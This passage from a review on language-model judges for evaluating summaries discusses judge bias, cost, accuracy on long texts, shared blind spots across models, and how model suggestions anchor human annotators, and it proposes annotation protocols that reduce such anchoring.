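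The choice of judge could also have changed the study's conclusion. DeepSeek's ratings suggested that false data lowered the writing models' faithfulness by 0.18 points, while Kimi K3's suggested a drop of only 0.05 points.

### Judging what is unnecessary

There is less evidence on how well language-model judges recognise unnecessary details. *Contrastive Decoding Mitigates Score Range Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025) uses a prompt with an instruction to penalise excess information, but the judge returns only a relevance rating. That rating also falls when something important is missing, so a low rating does not show whether the judge found unnecessary details.

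In *Token Distribution versus Data Volume*, Sood, Gardiner and Condell (2026) had two people and a judge label individual facts from machine-written meeting minutes. A fact counted as salient if the human-written minutes of the same meeting also contained it. According to the guidelines, this "is not a truth judgement".

On 267 facts, the two people agreed with each other with a kappa of 0.84, and the judge, Qwen2.5-72B, agreed with each of them with a kappa of 0.63. In 39 cases the two people agreed and the judge did not, and in 34 of these the judge accepted a fact that they considered unnecessary. A judge with this tendency would rate padded summaries as more concise than they are.

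Human agreement is high partly because what was important had already been decided in the reference minutes. Qwen2.5-72B is an older model, so a current one may do better.

Its leniency is the opposite of GPT-4o's over-marking of the hotel highlights. To correct for a judge's bias, a developer first has to measure it on the kind of text the judge will evaluate.

### Cheap, tireless and persuasive

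Paying crowd workers to mark the hotel highlights cost almost £800, while running the models two or three times cost less than $100. Language models can also be more accurate than the annotators they replace. *Incremental Summarization for Customer Support via Progressive Note-Taking and Agent Feedback* (2025) compares GPT-4o with human annotators on 522 customer-support summaries, using an expert's labels as the standard. GPT-4o did better on almost every measure and was about 15 times faster. The questions were simple, such as whether the summary covered the customer's problem.

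A longer source can make a language model less accurate as a judge. On the novels in *LongNovel*, Claude Sonnet 4.5's balanced accuracy fell from 75.5% with about 16,000 tokens of text to 67% with 100,000, while DeepSeek-v4-flash's rose from 78.5% to 83%. Some judges flagged a faithful sentence and then offered a "correction" identical to the original.

In Liu and colleagues' 2026 comparison of human and machine summaries, all five models used as judges rated the human summaries higher on informativeness and faithfulness, as people had done, although one might expect models to favour machine-written text.

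A more serious problem is that different models can miss the same errors. In *LongNovel*, a vote among three models was not significantly better than the best model alone. If all three have learned that the Forth Bridge opened in 1890, they may all fail to flag that date as missing from the article.

A human reviewer may not catch such mistakes either. In *Just Put a Human in the Loop?*, Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara (2025) had 410 crowd workers assign themes to quotations from community discussions. Without help, a majority of workers chose only 40% of the labels that GPT-4 had suggested. That share rose to between 81% and 87% when workers saw the suggestions, even though they could reject them. Telling workers that the suggestions came from AI made little difference, and the suggestions did not save time.

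The reviewed labels also made GPT-4 look much better. Its F1 was 0.47 against labels from workers who worked alone and 0.79 against labels from workers who had seen its suggestions. Choosing themes is more subjective than checking a date, so the effect may be weaker for factual errors. But these workers saw only labels, and a judge that also gives fluent reasons, as in the review by Atasoy and colleagues, might be more persuasive.

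### When a model proposes and a person decides

In the relabelling of DeFacto, the model searched widely for errors and the researchers removed its false alarms. This uncovered hundreds of errors that the crowd workers had missed. Two annotators agreed well on a sample of 150 summaries (kappa 0.73), but the model's suggestions could have influenced both of them.

Having annotators make a judgment before they see a model's suggestion could reduce this risk. In *AgentHallu* (2026), which is about AI agents rather than summaries, annotators first decide whether a hallucination occurred. They then check a model's suggestion about which step caused it and discuss any disagreements.

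For summaries, annotators could mark errors on their own and save their labels before seeing what the language model judge would add. Comparing their labels from before and after would show how much the judge's suggestions changed them. Including a few deliberately wrong suggestions would show how readily annotators accept them.

Some suggestions also take longer to check than others. If the judge flags "2 p.m." and quotes the line about 11 a.m., an annotator can confirm the error in seconds. If it flags "1890", there is no passage to quote, so the annotator has to search the whole article. If the judge misses "1890", an annotator who reviews only its suggestions won't check the date. Annotators therefore need to check some summaries in full without the judge's help, both to find what it misses and to measure its accuracy fairly.
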